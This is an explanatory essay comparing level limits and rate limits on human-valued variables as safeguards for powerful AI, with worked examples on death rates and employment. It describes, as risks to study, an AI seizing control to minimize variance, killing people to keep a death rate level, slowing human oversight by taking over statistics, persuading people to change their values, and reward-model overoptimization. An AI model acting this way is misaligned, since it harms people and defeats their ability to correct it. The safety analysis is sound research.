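# Limits on the rate of change of human-valued variables versus limits on their level

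## Level limits, rate limits and the reason for having either

Level limits and rate limits restrict what a powerful AI system may do to *human-valued variables*, which are measurable features of the world whose values matter to people. A level limit requires a variable, such as the death rate, the share of adults in paid work or the air temperature, to stay between fixed lower and upper bounds. A rate limit caps how much the variable may change per unit of time, but does not cap the total change over many years.

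AI safety researchers are interested in such rules because they worry that a very competent system could pursue the goal its designers gave it and wreck whatever the goal leaves out. Keeping each variable within a fixed range around its present level would prevent much of this damage, but it would also prevent much improvement. Some people would therefore rather limit how fast the variables change, without limiting how far they can eventually move.

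### What happens to the variables an objective leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stated the worry compactly in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment replying to Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation that likened belief in a coming superintelligence to religion. Russell wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them and k is smaller than n, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. The argument does not depend on machine consciousness. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* (2017) reproduces the preceding lines, in which Russell gives two premises. The first is that human values are very hard to pin down, so the objective may not match them. The second is that any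 sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both help with the assigned task.

A toy budget shows how optimization can cut a valued service to zero. A planning system divides 100 units of a region's money among factories (p), hospitals (h) and parks (a), so that p + h + a = 100. Its objective is factory output, which rises with p, so the best plan is p = 100, h = 0, a = 0. Hospitals get nothing because the objective has no term for them, and every unit moved from them to factories raises output. This remains true with diminishing returns. If output is √p, the hundredth unit adds much less than the first, but it still adds something. Adding hospitals to the objective, making it √p + √h, is only a partial fix. The system then splits the money evenly between factories and hospitals, and parks still get nothing.

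The word "often" matters in Russell's sentence because not every omitted variable goes to an extreme. Omitted variables do so when they compete with the objective for something scarce, or when they move as a by-product of pursuing it. If parks cost nothing and took up no useful land, the system would gain nothing by changing them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later worked out conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily low utility.

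*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell on the Alignment Forum, questions whether modest targets remove an AI's incentive to seek control. In its example, an AI that makes widgets can choose among five policies: making 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 30 by inventing new ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world and turning everything to widget production. An AI told to maximize widgets has reason to choose the last policy. Telling it to make 15 widgets, or between 20 and 30, seems to make taking over the world pointless. If the incentive to seek control comes from pursuing unusual values of a variable, asking only for usual values ought to remove most of it.

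### Holding valued variables in a range

The proposal is therefore to list the variables people care about and require each to stay roughly where it is now. In the toy budget, requiring that hospitals receive between 30 and 40 units changes the best plan to p = 70, h = 30, a = 0. The hospitals stay open, as intended, but they get the minimum allowed because each unit taken from them still raises the objective. The parks get nothing because nobody put them on the list.

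The idea that a complicated thing survives by keeping certain variables in range is much older than AI safety. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he looked for a definition of survival that an experimenter could check. He noticed that an animal's variables differ greatly in how much they matter to its survival. Cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 inch is trivial, while a drop in his systolic blood pressure from 120 mm Hg to 30 soon kills him. Ashby used the term *essential variables* for those that are closely related to survival and linked to each other, so that a marked change in one sooner or later brings marked changes in the others. On his definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside given limits.

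Ashby thought that naming the species settles which variables are essential and what their limits are, and that experiment can find both. The experimenter disturbs one variable after another. Some deviations pass, but others grow until the animal has turned into something very different. The essential variables are those whose disturbance leads to this second result.

Ashby's example is blood glucose, which the body keeps within a range. The tissues starve below about 0.06 per cent, and other bad effects follow above about 0.18 per cent. Before glucose falls to the lower limit, at roughly 0.07 per cent, the body releases adrenaline, which prompts the liver to turn stored glycogen into glucose for the blood, and appetite grows. When glucose climbs too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the liver removes glucose from the blood. Ashby then extended the account to civilised life, where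 a house narrows the range of temperatures its owner's skin meets, and a car's springs and brakes narrow the range of stresses on its passengers' bones.

Ashby's limits differ from a range drawn around today's death rate because they mark where harm begins. Too little glucose injures the animal and so does too much, which justifies a bound on each side. Today's death rate is just the variable's current value, and nobody is harmed when it falls. One of Ashby's household examples fits the death rate better. He wrote that chimneys keep irritating smoke near its optimum, which is zero.

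Ashby also gives two reasons to be careful about holding variables constant. Doing so may require vigorous activity in other variables, as when a thermostat has to be very active to keep a bath at one temperature. And in a stable system, fixing one variable can make the rest unstable. So a rule that held employment steady might do it by making wages or working hours fluctuate widely. Whether it would is an empirical question, but the stability of the listed variables is no evidence that the unlisted ones are stable.

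Roland Pihlakas has argued since 2017 that AI designers should copy the biological pattern. The usual word for it is *homeostasis*, the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions within workable bounds. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, contrasts it with maximization. A maximizer always has a use for more of whatever it pursues. An organism needs food, water, warmth and company, each in a sufficient amount, and twice the normal amount of food doesn't make up for a lack of water. He would therefore give the agent a target for each objective and penalize departures in both directions. With xᵢ for the actual value of objective i, sᵢ for its target (the *setpoint*) and wᵢ for its weight, a simple version is

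U = −Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − sᵢ)²

A utility function that squares each objective's deviation from its setpoint leads an agent to balance its objectives. With equal weights, two objectives that each miss their setpoints by 1 give a total penalty of 2, while a single objective that misses by 2 gives a penalty of 4. The agent therefore gains most by working on whichever objective is furthest from its setpoint.

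Pihlakas gives several reasons for thinking such an agent safer. Once it has made its 100 paperclips and its other objectives are in a comfortable range, it can stop, since it has nothing more to gain. Extreme effort on one objective tends to pull the others away from their targets, so the utility function discourages it. And because the design assumes from the start that people may change the setpoints, an agent near equilibrium has no strong incentive to stop them. He acknowledges unsolved problems, including how to make an agent accept new targets without either resisting the changes or causing them itself.

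Here, a rate limit is a cap on how fast a variable may change. Pihlakas uses the term "rate-limited objectives" differently, to mean needs that people can satisfy for now but that come back, such as the need for novelty.

The strongest case against relying on setpoints comes from the widget example again. Tell the AI to keep production v at 15, and give it the utility −(v − 15)². In a world with random events, the AI can only maximize the expected value of this, which splits into two parts:

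E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The second part is harmless, because the AI brings it to zero by doing its job and keeping average production at 15. The first part is the variance, the spread of production around its average, and the score keeps improving as the spread shrinks. Suppose ordinary good management gives an average of 15 with a standard deviation of 3, for an expected score of −9. Spare factories and a captured supply chain might cut the standard deviation to 0.1, for a score of −0.01. Average production would still be an ordinary 15, but its variance would be unusually low. The AI therefore still gains from more control, up to removing people who might interfere, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* concludes.

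A flat range, with no penalty inside it, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the agent can still gain by making the variable less likely to leave the range. The problem comes from making the range a *goal* that the agent must protect against anything that could disturb it. A rule that only forbids the agent's own actions from pushing a variable out of the range gives the agent less incentive to control the rest of the world. But applying that rule requires distinguishing the agent's effects from everyone else's, which is hard.

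Current technical work uses ranges of this sort, mostly to keep the agent itself in working order. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives each of an agent's internal variables, such as energy, thermal load or uncertainty, a preferred operating range from v_min to v_max, with soft edges where the designer wants them. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines reward as the reduction of a drive, where a drive is a deviation from the homeostatic optimum. These ranges could keep a robot from overheating without limiting its effect on the death rate. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies Ashby's essential variables to an agent's task objectives instead, and adds an outer loop that revises the goal itself when ordinary corrections keep failing. None of these proposals yet limits human-valued variables.

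Russell himself later proposed a different answer, machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore behave more deferentially. This approach doesn't require anyone to list the valued variables in advance, as limits do. The toy parks show what happens to anything left off such a list.

### Which variables, and why their speed might matter

There is some reason to hope that such a list could be completed. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, the pseudonymous writer Q Home (2025) proposes that by default people only care about variables they could, in principle, easily optimize or comprehend. People couldn't have formed preferences about things they had no way to influence or understand, and new values grow out of old ones, so the things people value should mostly be simple and tractable features of the world.

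Q Home uses a green ball in someone's field of vision to illustrate what makes a variable easy to comprehend. The ball is easier to follow if it doesn't teleport or abruptly change direction, has few distinct parts, and moves slowly compared with other things in view. The same criteria help distinguish which facts about a diamond people care about. People care about the diamond as an object and how it looks, but are less likely to care about individual photons bouncing off it, partly because photons are so fast relative to anything people do.

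One commenter objected that people often value things nobody fully comprehends. A friend, for example, is another mind, and a friend's capacity to surprise is part of what makes the friendship worth having. Q Home replied that in such cases people care about comprehensible properties of an incomprehensible thing. The exchange didn't settle the matter, and the principle remains a conjecture that hasn't been fully formalized.

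Q Home's principle concerns which variables people come to value, and the part relevant here is low speed. The principle doesn't imply that fast change in a variable people already value does any harm, but it could be extended into a reason to limit speed as such. If slow change helps people follow a variable, and they must be able to follow it to care about it, then a system that makes the death rate or the employment rate jump about may leave them unable to follow it, even when every value is acceptable. Some fast changes would still be easy to understand, such as a sudden halving of the death rate.

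### The limits in symbols

In this section, xₜ is the value of a human-valued variable in period t (a year, for example), and x₀ is its value when the rule starts.

A *level limit* consists of two fixed numbers, L and U, and the requirement

L ≤ xₜ ≤ U, for every t.

The variable may never fall below L or rise above U. Proposals of this kind usually set L slightly below x₀ and U slightly above it.

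A *rate limit* consists of one fixed number, r, and the requirement

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| ≤ r, for every t.

Under this rule, the variable may rise or fall by at most r from one period to the next. The rule does not include the starting value x₀ or any limit on the distance from it.

The *permitted range* is the set of values that the limit allows the variable to take at a given time. Under a level limit, it is always the interval from L to U. Under a rate limit, it is the interval from xₜ₋₁ − r to xₜ₋₁ + r, so it moves as the variable changes.

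A *re-centred range* looks at first like a relaxed level limit. It keeps the idea of a range around normal, but measures normal from the variable's recent value. With cₜ for the centre and d for the distance allowed on each side, the requirement is

cₜ − d ≤ xₜ ≤ cₜ + d.

Suppose the regulator re-centres the range every period, so that the centre is always last period's value, cₜ = xₜ₋₁. Substitute that and subtract xₜ₋₁ throughout:

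−d ≤ xₜ − xₜ₋₁ ≤ d, which is the same as |xₜ − xₜ₋₁| ≤ d.

A level limit that keeps a variable within d of its previous value is a rate limit with r = d, and the two rules permit exactly the same histories. If someone asks an AI system to keep employment within 2 percentage points of normal, and takes last year's figure as normal, they have asked for a rate limit of 2 points a year. Employment could fall from 60 per cent to 58, then 56, then 54, and be within 2 points of normal every year. A range that moves only occasionally behaves differently, and its effect depends heavily on who moves it and on what grounds.

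The formulas depend on a few unstated choices. One is the length of the period. A rule that compares yearly figures and allows a change of 1.2 points a year lets the whole change happen in a single week, while a rule that compares monthly figures and allows 0.1 points a month permits the same yearly total but forbids the jump. Another is whether r is the same in both directions, since a rule could allow fast falls but only slow rises. A third is whether r is an absolute amount or a percentage. A death rate that falls by 5 per cent a year halves in about thirteen and a half years and never reaches zero.

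### Two running examples

Two variables serve as test cases throughout. One is the annual death rate per 1,000 people, adjusted for age so that it doesn't rise just because the population is ageing. The other is the share of adults in paid work. All figures for both are invented round numbers.

Suppose a country of 10 million people has a death rate of 8 per 1,000, and a level limit keeps the rate between 7 and 9. An AI system then finds treatments that would bring the rate down to 4, but the limit doesn't allow it to fall below 7. The upper bound protects people, but the lower bound causes 30,000 preventable deaths a year for as long as the rule stands.

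The result could be worse than a lost opportunity. Q Home quotes a passage on low-impact AI about a system that cures cancer and then kills a corresponding number of people to keep the planetary death rate level. If the range is a goal the system has to secure, and not just a restriction on harmful actions, then killing is one way to meet it.

A rate limit looks much better here. With r = 0.5 per year, the death rate may go from 8 to 7.5, then to 7, and it reaches 4 after eight years, so the rule slows the improvement without blocking it. It also stops a catastrophe from arriving all at once, since a policy that would push the rate from 8 to 20 in a single year breaks the rule. But people die during the delay who could have been saved, and a smaller version of the perverse incentive remains. If the treatments would cut the rate by 2 in their first year, a system bound to r = 0.5 has to hold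 back three quarters of that benefit or offset it.

The obvious fix for the death rate is to drop the lower bound and the limit on falls. The rate would have to stay below 9, or rise by no more than 0.5 a year, but it could fall as far and as fast as medicine allows. This works well because almost everyone agrees that a lower death rate is better. When people agree on which direction is good, one-sided limits mostly avoid blocking improvement.

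Paid work is the harder case because people disagree about which direction of change counts as harm. Suppose 60 per cent of adults have paid jobs and AI systems could do most of that work. A fall to 20 per cent might mean that people have incomes without jobs and spend their days as they like, or that they have lost their earnings, their bargaining power and much of their social standing. A rise to 90 per cent could reflect opportunity or compulsion. A one-sided limit would require someone to decide in advance which direction to prevent.

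A level limit of 55 to 65 per cent also favours one outcome. It permanently keeps the share within five points of its present 60 per cent, which rules out both the future that some people hope for and the one that others fear. A rate limit of 1 point a year leaves the outcome open, because the share can still fall from 60 to 20 per cent in forty years, and people can reverse the fall at any point if they dislike where it is going. If they never decide to, the share can keep falling to zero.

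Both examples limit a variable in the world, but a limit could also apply to people's values. How much people care about having a job can change independently of how many of them have one. A persuasive AI system could keep the employment share at 60 per cent, complying with either kind of limit, while it persuaded most of the population to stop caring about work. Under a rate limit, employment could also fall by a percentage point a year while people cared about paid work as much as ever, leaving more of them unhappy each year. A rule about how fast an AI system may change what people want would need its own measurements and justification. Pihlakas's condition that an agent shouldn't induce changes in its own setpoints is already close to such a rule. The limits examined from here on apply to the death rate and the employment share, and don't restrict changes in how people value either.

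## What a rate limit guarantees

A rate limit guarantees a delay, because a variable that can change by only so much each year needs at least a certain number of years to move far. A level limit instead restricts the values the variable can reach, and neither limit implies the other.

The level limit of 55 to 65 per cent on the share of adults in paid work would allow the share to drop from 65 to 55 in one year, climb back the next, and repeat this indefinitely. In a country with 8 million adults, each drop would put 800,000 people out of work. A rate limit of 1 percentage point a year prevents these swings, but it allows the slow slide from 60 per cent to zero, which the level limit would have stopped after five years.

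Each limit implies a weak form of the other. A variable can't change by more than the width of its allowed range, so this level limit also caps yearly change at 10 points. Over T years, a rate limit of r per year keeps the variable within r × T of its starting value, so a cap of 1 point a year keeps the share between 55 and 65 for the first five years. Someone who only cares about those five years loses nothing by choosing the rate limit.

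### The response-time condition

Suppose harm begins when the variable reaches some level H, and call the distance from its present value to H the *margin*, m. Changes of at most r a year add up to at most n × r over n years:

|xₙ − x₀| ≤ n × r

If a variable can change by at most r per year and is now m away from the level at which it causes harm, that harm is at least m/r years away, even if every change goes in the wrong direction.

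This delay only helps if somebody uses it. The *response time*, τ, is the time needed to detect a harmful change, decide to stop it, and have the decision take effect. Meanwhile the variable can travel as far as r × τ, so the rate limit protects people only if

r × τ < m.

This example applies the condition to paid employment, using invented numbers. The share of adults in paid work is 60 per cent, and harm begins at 45 per cent, where taxes on wages no longer cover pensions, so the margin is 15 points. With a cap of 1 point a year, harm is at least fifteen years away. The country needs three years to tell a real trend from ordinary ups and downs, four to debate and legislate, and three more for the new measures to work. The response time is therefore ten years, and r × τ is 10 points. At worst, the share stops falling at 50 per cent, 5 points above the level where harm begins.

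If the cap is raised to 2 points a year and nothing else changes, harm may be only seven and a half years away, while the response still takes ten. In that case, the share falls below 45 per cent in the eighth year and stops falling at 40. If the cap also applies to increases, the share needs another two and a half years to climb back to 45. The country then spends five years below the harmful level, half of them after its response has taken effect.

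The condition can also fail when the cap doesn't change. Suppose the cap stays at 1 point a year, and over eight years the share falls from 60 to 52 per cent for reasons that nearly everyone finds acceptable, such as earlier retirement. A harmful change then begins. The margin is now 7 points, which the change could use up in seven years, but the country still needs ten years to respond. The rule no longer protects people because the formula for a rate limit includes neither the harmful level nor the distance to it. A designer could lower r as the margin shrinks, but the rule would then depend on a level.

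Meeting the condition doesn't ensure safety either. People may never notice the change, or may notice and do nothing. An AI system could also lengthen the response time while obeying the cap, for instance by gradually taking over the statistical work that would reveal the trend. Applying the condition also requires knowing m. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimizing an imperfect objective becomes harmful, and they therefore call for a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI systems. Their argument is about AI objectives, but a similar difficulty applies to social variables. The 45 per cent figure above was made up, and with a real employment share, the choice of r would depend on a guess about m.

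### How far small steps reach

Rate limits that look strict can still allow very large changes over time. A variable that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35 years. After a century it is about seven times its original size, and after two centuries about fifty times.

Setting r to the variable's usual yearly change can allow a much larger shift over time than past changes produced, because undirected changes mostly cancel out. If paid work has always gone up or down by about a point a year, a cap of 1 point a year would still allow it to fall by a point every year.

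If a variable takes 100 steps, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, it typically ends about 10 units from where it started. The square of its total change is the sum of 100 squared steps, each equal to 1, plus the products of different steps, which average out to zero. The average squared distance is therefore 100, and the typical distance is its square root, 10. An optimizer that picks the direction of every step can move the variable 100 units. After n steps, the typical random distance is √n and the optimizer's is n, so the gap widens with time. After 10,000 steps, the two distances are 100 and 10,000 units.

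The optimizer doesn't need complete control. If 60 of the 100 steps go up and 40 go down, the variable ends 20 units away, twice the typical distance for random steps. So a century of harmless 1-point fluctuations is poor evidence that a cap of 1 point a year is safe once an optimizer pushes in one direction.

Training runs for language models show steps adding up in this directed way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models to score well with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They measured each model's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Their training algorithm penalizes moving far from a *recent* version of the model, which controls how fast the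 model changes. In most runs they did not penalize distance from the *original* version. The KL divergence from the original grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the steps were random, one would expect d to grow only with the square root of that number.

### Intervals, percentages and the number of variables

If a yearly cap compares one 31 December with the next, employment could collapse in spring and recover by winter without breaking it. The full change allowed for each of two years can also happen within days, one on 30 December and the other on 1 January. With r = 1, that is a change of 2 points in three days, while r × τ gives less than a hundredth of a point. Over a ten-year response, this timing raises the worst case only from 10 points to 11. So the measurement interval matters most to institutions that can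 react quickly. They could take readings every month, but monthly figures are noisier, and averaging out the noise adds to the response time.

A percentage cap allows smaller absolute changes as a variable falls, while an absolute cap allows the same change every year. A share that starts at 60 per cent and falls by 2 per cent of its value each year drops 1.2 points in the first year and less in each later year, so it takes about 14.2 years to reach 45 per cent. At a fixed 1.2 points a year, it would take 12.5 years. A percentage cap also depends on how the variable is described. If the death rate is 8 per 1,000, a 2 per cent cap allows it to change by 0.16 per 1,000 in a year. The same population has a survival rate of 992 per 1,000, and 2 per cent of that is almost 20, so a cap on survival would let the death rate more than triple in a single year. An absolute cap allows the same change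 under either description, because each additional death means one fewer survivor.

When several variables are capped separately, their combined effect can change much faster than any one cap allows. Wage income per adult is the share of adults in work, times the hours each works, times the hourly wage. If each of the three is capped at a change of 2 per cent a year and all fall together, income can fall by 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, a year and halve in less than twelve years. Any one of them alone would take about thirty-four years to halve. An optimizer that gains from a lower wage bill has reason to lower all three at once, so a designer who cares about income should cap the rate of change of income itself.

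A cap on changes in a national average can also allow large local changes. A national cap of 1 point a year would let every paid job disappear within a year from a region with 1.5 per cent of the country's adults, because that lowers the national share of adults in paid work by only 0.9 points. Separate regional caps would prevent this, though each would need its own measurements.

### Optimizing an incomplete objective

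This arithmetic applies to variables that someone has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied unlisted variables and turned Russell's remark about unconstrained variables into a theorem.

In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, so the human's true utility, U, rises strictly with every attribute. Resources are scarce, which is represented by a cost function C that also rises strictly with every attribute. A state of the world is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The human can change the world only through a robot, whose objective, the *proxy*, depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot changes the world continuously, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

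In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

In an invented example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. The robot shifts resources towards revenue and engagement. At first this raises utility, which peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy keeps rising past that point, so the robot keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. By then the proxy has risen continuously from 2 to 14.1, while true utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

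Utility stops falling there because diversity and well-being can't go below zero in this version. The main theorem covers cases where attributes can fall much further. It shows that optimizing the proxy can push utility below any given level, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, provided that the feasible states with at least a given utility always form a *compact* set, meaning one that is closed and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, this condition means that a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad.

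This is usually true because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of resources. Compactness follows if sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the resources needed per additional unit of an attribute never drop below some positive amount. The robot then keeps increasing something that adds almost no utility, using resources taken from things that people value at least as much as before. Without diminishing returns, the conclusion can fail. If utility is p + h and the resource constraint is p + h ≤ 100, a robot that maximizes only p can keep moving units from h to p forever without changing utility.

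The model describes the robot's path by its rate of change, but the theorem applies at any speed because the proof only needs the proxy to approach its maximum eventually. Halving the rate doubles the time before the loss but doesn't change its size. So a rate limit only postpones the bad outcome unless someone uses the extra time to act. A level limit puts a floor under an omitted attribute, which keeps it from falling far enough to make the loss unbounded. But the loss is unbounded again if even one omitted attribute has no floor, and if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

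How well these results apply to real variables depends on whether more is always better. One conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that it relied heavily on the assumptions of strict increase without discussing them much, and that the theorems restate fairly simple intuitions. Another doubted that a fixed function producing a single number could capture human preferences in general. The death rate fits the model reasonably well, but paid work doesn't, because people disagree about whether more of it is better. The model also keeps the cost function fixed, so it doesn't allow for an invention that lowers all costs at once.

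### Holding the omitted attributes constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then looked for ways to get value from such a robot, starting with one that keeps every attribute the proxy doesn't mention at its starting value. The human writes a proxy that agrees with true utility as long as those attributes don't change, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility.

This remedy is a level limit of zero width on every attribute left out of the proxy objective. It assumes that the robot can identify a large and unknown set of attributes and avoid affecting them, which the paper acknowledges is hard. It also assumes that nothing else changes those attributes. A reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the proxy. To hold the height constant, the robot has to keep cutting the tree. The reviewer concluded that the remedy only suits a static environment where only the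 robot causes change, and still considered the objection unanswered after the authors' reply.

### Updating the objective in time

The other remedy lets the human intervene at regular intervals of length δ. Each time, the human looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Review alone guarantees nothing, because between two reviews a badly behaved robot could increase the proxy by raising one listed attribute a tiny amount while destroying a huge amount of an unlisted one. If the human has to plan for the worst case, the best choice is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

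The idea works if the robot is also *efficient* and slow. An efficient robot lowers an unlisted attribute only when it uses the freed resources to raise a listed one. If the human puts the J attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy, then within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient improvement of the proxy also improves true utility. A robot with maximum speed ε can travel at most ε × δ before the next review, so the human is sure to gain if every state within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood.

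This is the response-time condition in another form, with the speed ε in place of r, the interval δ in place of τ, and the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood in place of m. The paper describes the speed restriction as requiring the robot not to change the world too quickly for humans to react. But while the margin in the employment example was the distance to a harmful level, here it is the distance over which the present objective can still be trusted, and the human gets a new margin with each new objective.

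That margin can shrink to nothing, as the content example shows. If revenue and engagement each rise by 0.5 a month from their starting value of 1, they reach 4 after six months, and utility rises from 16 to 19.7. The human sees that revenue and engagement are still the most sensitive attributes and correctly leaves them in the proxy. Six months later, utility is back at 16. The six-month interval between reviews was safe in the first half of the year, but in the second half the robot passed the best point after two months and kept going until the gains were gone. Monthly reviews would have caught it at the best point.

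The example also shows that capping the speed of the listed attributes does not cap the speed of the others. Revenue and engagement never rose faster than 0.5 a month, but diversity and well-being each fell by about 0.4 in the seventh month and by about 1.8 in the twelfth. If the robot continues, they lose their last full unit in about four days. The theorem's ε limits the combined speed of all L attributes, so enforcing it requires measuring attributes that nobody thought to put in the objective. Separate caps also add up. If each of 100 attributes may move at speed r, the world as a whole can move at 10r, because straight-line distance grows with the square root of the number of attributes.

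The human also needs to know a lot. A reviewer pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes requires the true utility function and the cost function, and that someone who had the true utility function could give it to the robot. The objection is serious but somewhat overstates what the remedy needs. The human has to rank attributes and value changes near the current state, which is easier than valuing every possible state but still more than anyone can do reliably for a whole society. The model also assumes that the human sees the world perfectly at each review and that decisions take effect at once, so δ omits most of the ten-year response time in the employment example. Lastly, the robot must not interfere with the human's ability to change the objective.

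The paper proves a stronger result for the two remedies combined. If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all the others constant, the process converges to the best feasible state. This result requires the assumptions of both remedies.

### What later work adds

The rise and fall in the content example has since turned up in experiments. In the language-model runs of Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models trained on its labels served as proxies. As training continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

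R = d(α − β log d),

where d is the distance from the original model and α and β depend on the proxy. By this formula, the gold score peaks at some distance and is back at its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The paper notes that the curves look very similar to those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

These runs also offer a rare comparison of the two kinds of limit. An explicit penalty on distance from the original model worked like stopping early, and gave no better gold score at any given distance. The algorithm's built-in control on how fast the model changes seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues couldn't explain why, and warned that the results for the explicit penalty might be particularly sensitive to training settings. This is therefore weak evidence for limiting speed.

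Researchers disagree about whether more optimization must eventually do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that heavy optimization can be useless or harmful, depending on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that when extreme errors are rare enough, loosening the limit on distance from the original model can make true utility arbitrarily high. When extreme errors are more common, limiting that distance doesn't prevent failure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and finds that how they depend on each other matters.

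These results don't contradict Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because the harm has a different source. In the work on extreme errors, the agent picks options that the measure overrates. In the resource model, the measure may be perfectly accurate about revenue and engagement, and the harm comes from what the robot takes away to raise them. Experiments show that such harm isn't automatic. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed objectives and scored them on the true one. In a traffic simulation, penalizing lane changes too lightly produced misaligned behaviour, while penalizing acceleration too lightly did not. But a complete list of attributes doesn't guarantee safety. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose objective is right except that it gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate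 state. The agent stays in that state forever instead of pursuing the real goal.

Updating the objective has also been tested more directly. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting optimization over a distance d into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. Going from one stage to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of updating on a small language model, again with a larger model in place of human judges. Far from the starting model, the gold score became negative after one round, but it stayed positive after four rounds when every round restarted from the original model. The gains from updating levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every design.

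The starting point of each round made a large difference. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the distance from the original compounded. The model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, despite new preference data each round. Under the response-time condition, a late response still stops the damage at r × τ, but in these runs, correcting the objective after the damage often failed to undo it. However, the experiments used small models and simulated judges, and no real society can restart from an original copy.

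In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take the pessimistic result further. They ask how much information about human preferences a designer would have to supply to keep a very capable agent safe if it has a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the value of uninformed behaviour, which is mostly harmless, and the much lower value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. The information required grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective must cover in case some are unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

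The calculation assumes that the agent can't use the value of one outcome to infer the value of any other, except perhaps others in the same cluster. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalization to future work. If the result holds, it also applies to a rate limit written into the objective, because an outcome in the model can be a whole history of observations, which makes a penalty for fast change part of a fixed objective. The paper also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than uninformed behaviour even when its objective contains very little information. It proposes updating the objective continually while the agent works, a remedy that might not sacrifice capability, but leaves open the conditions under which this would prevent a catastrophe.

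## How a permitted range moves one step at a time

In the language-model experiments, when each round of training continued from the previous round's model, the distance from the original model compounded. A permitted range can also move repeatedly in one direction, with each move justified by the position the last one reached. This is called *ratcheting*.

If a rule allows any new value within a distance d of the last accepted value, ratcheting can eventually take the variable to any value at all, because each accepted value becomes the point from which the next change is measured. Getting from x₀ to y takes at least |y − x₀| / d steps, rounded up. With d = 2 points, the share of adults in paid work can fall from 60 per cent to 20 per cent in twenty allowed steps.

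The rule permits the variable to move that far, but the variable will get there only if something keeps pushing it in one direction. The argument also assumes that every value on the way is available. An immovable floor at 45 per cent would end the sequence there.

### With and without a decision

A pure rate limit sets no range around a chosen normal value, so nobody has to approve a change in level. Employment can fall from 60 per cent to 20 per cent without a vote, as long as it falls slowly enough.

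A permitted range can also move without a vote if a formula re-centres it automatically. Re-centring the range on last year's value limits only the rate of change, and a slower formula lowers the maximum rate without limiting the level. Suppose employment must stay within 2 points of its average over the previous ten years. If it falls steadily by v points a year, it is 5.5v points below that average, so v can be at most 2/5.5, or about 0.36. At that rate, employment takes about 41 years to fall from 60 per cent to 45, and then it can keep falling. Designers of AI agents make a similar choice when they decide whether to penalize change since the agent's last step or since some earlier state.

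A fixed range moves only when somebody revises it, but small revisions can add up. Suppose employment reaches the floor of 55 per cent, and a legislature lowers the floor to 52 because that is only slightly below what people already live with. Three more cuts of the same size bring the floor to 43, below the 45 per cent at which pensions fail in the earlier example, even though the legislature never approved a cut of more than 3 points at a time.

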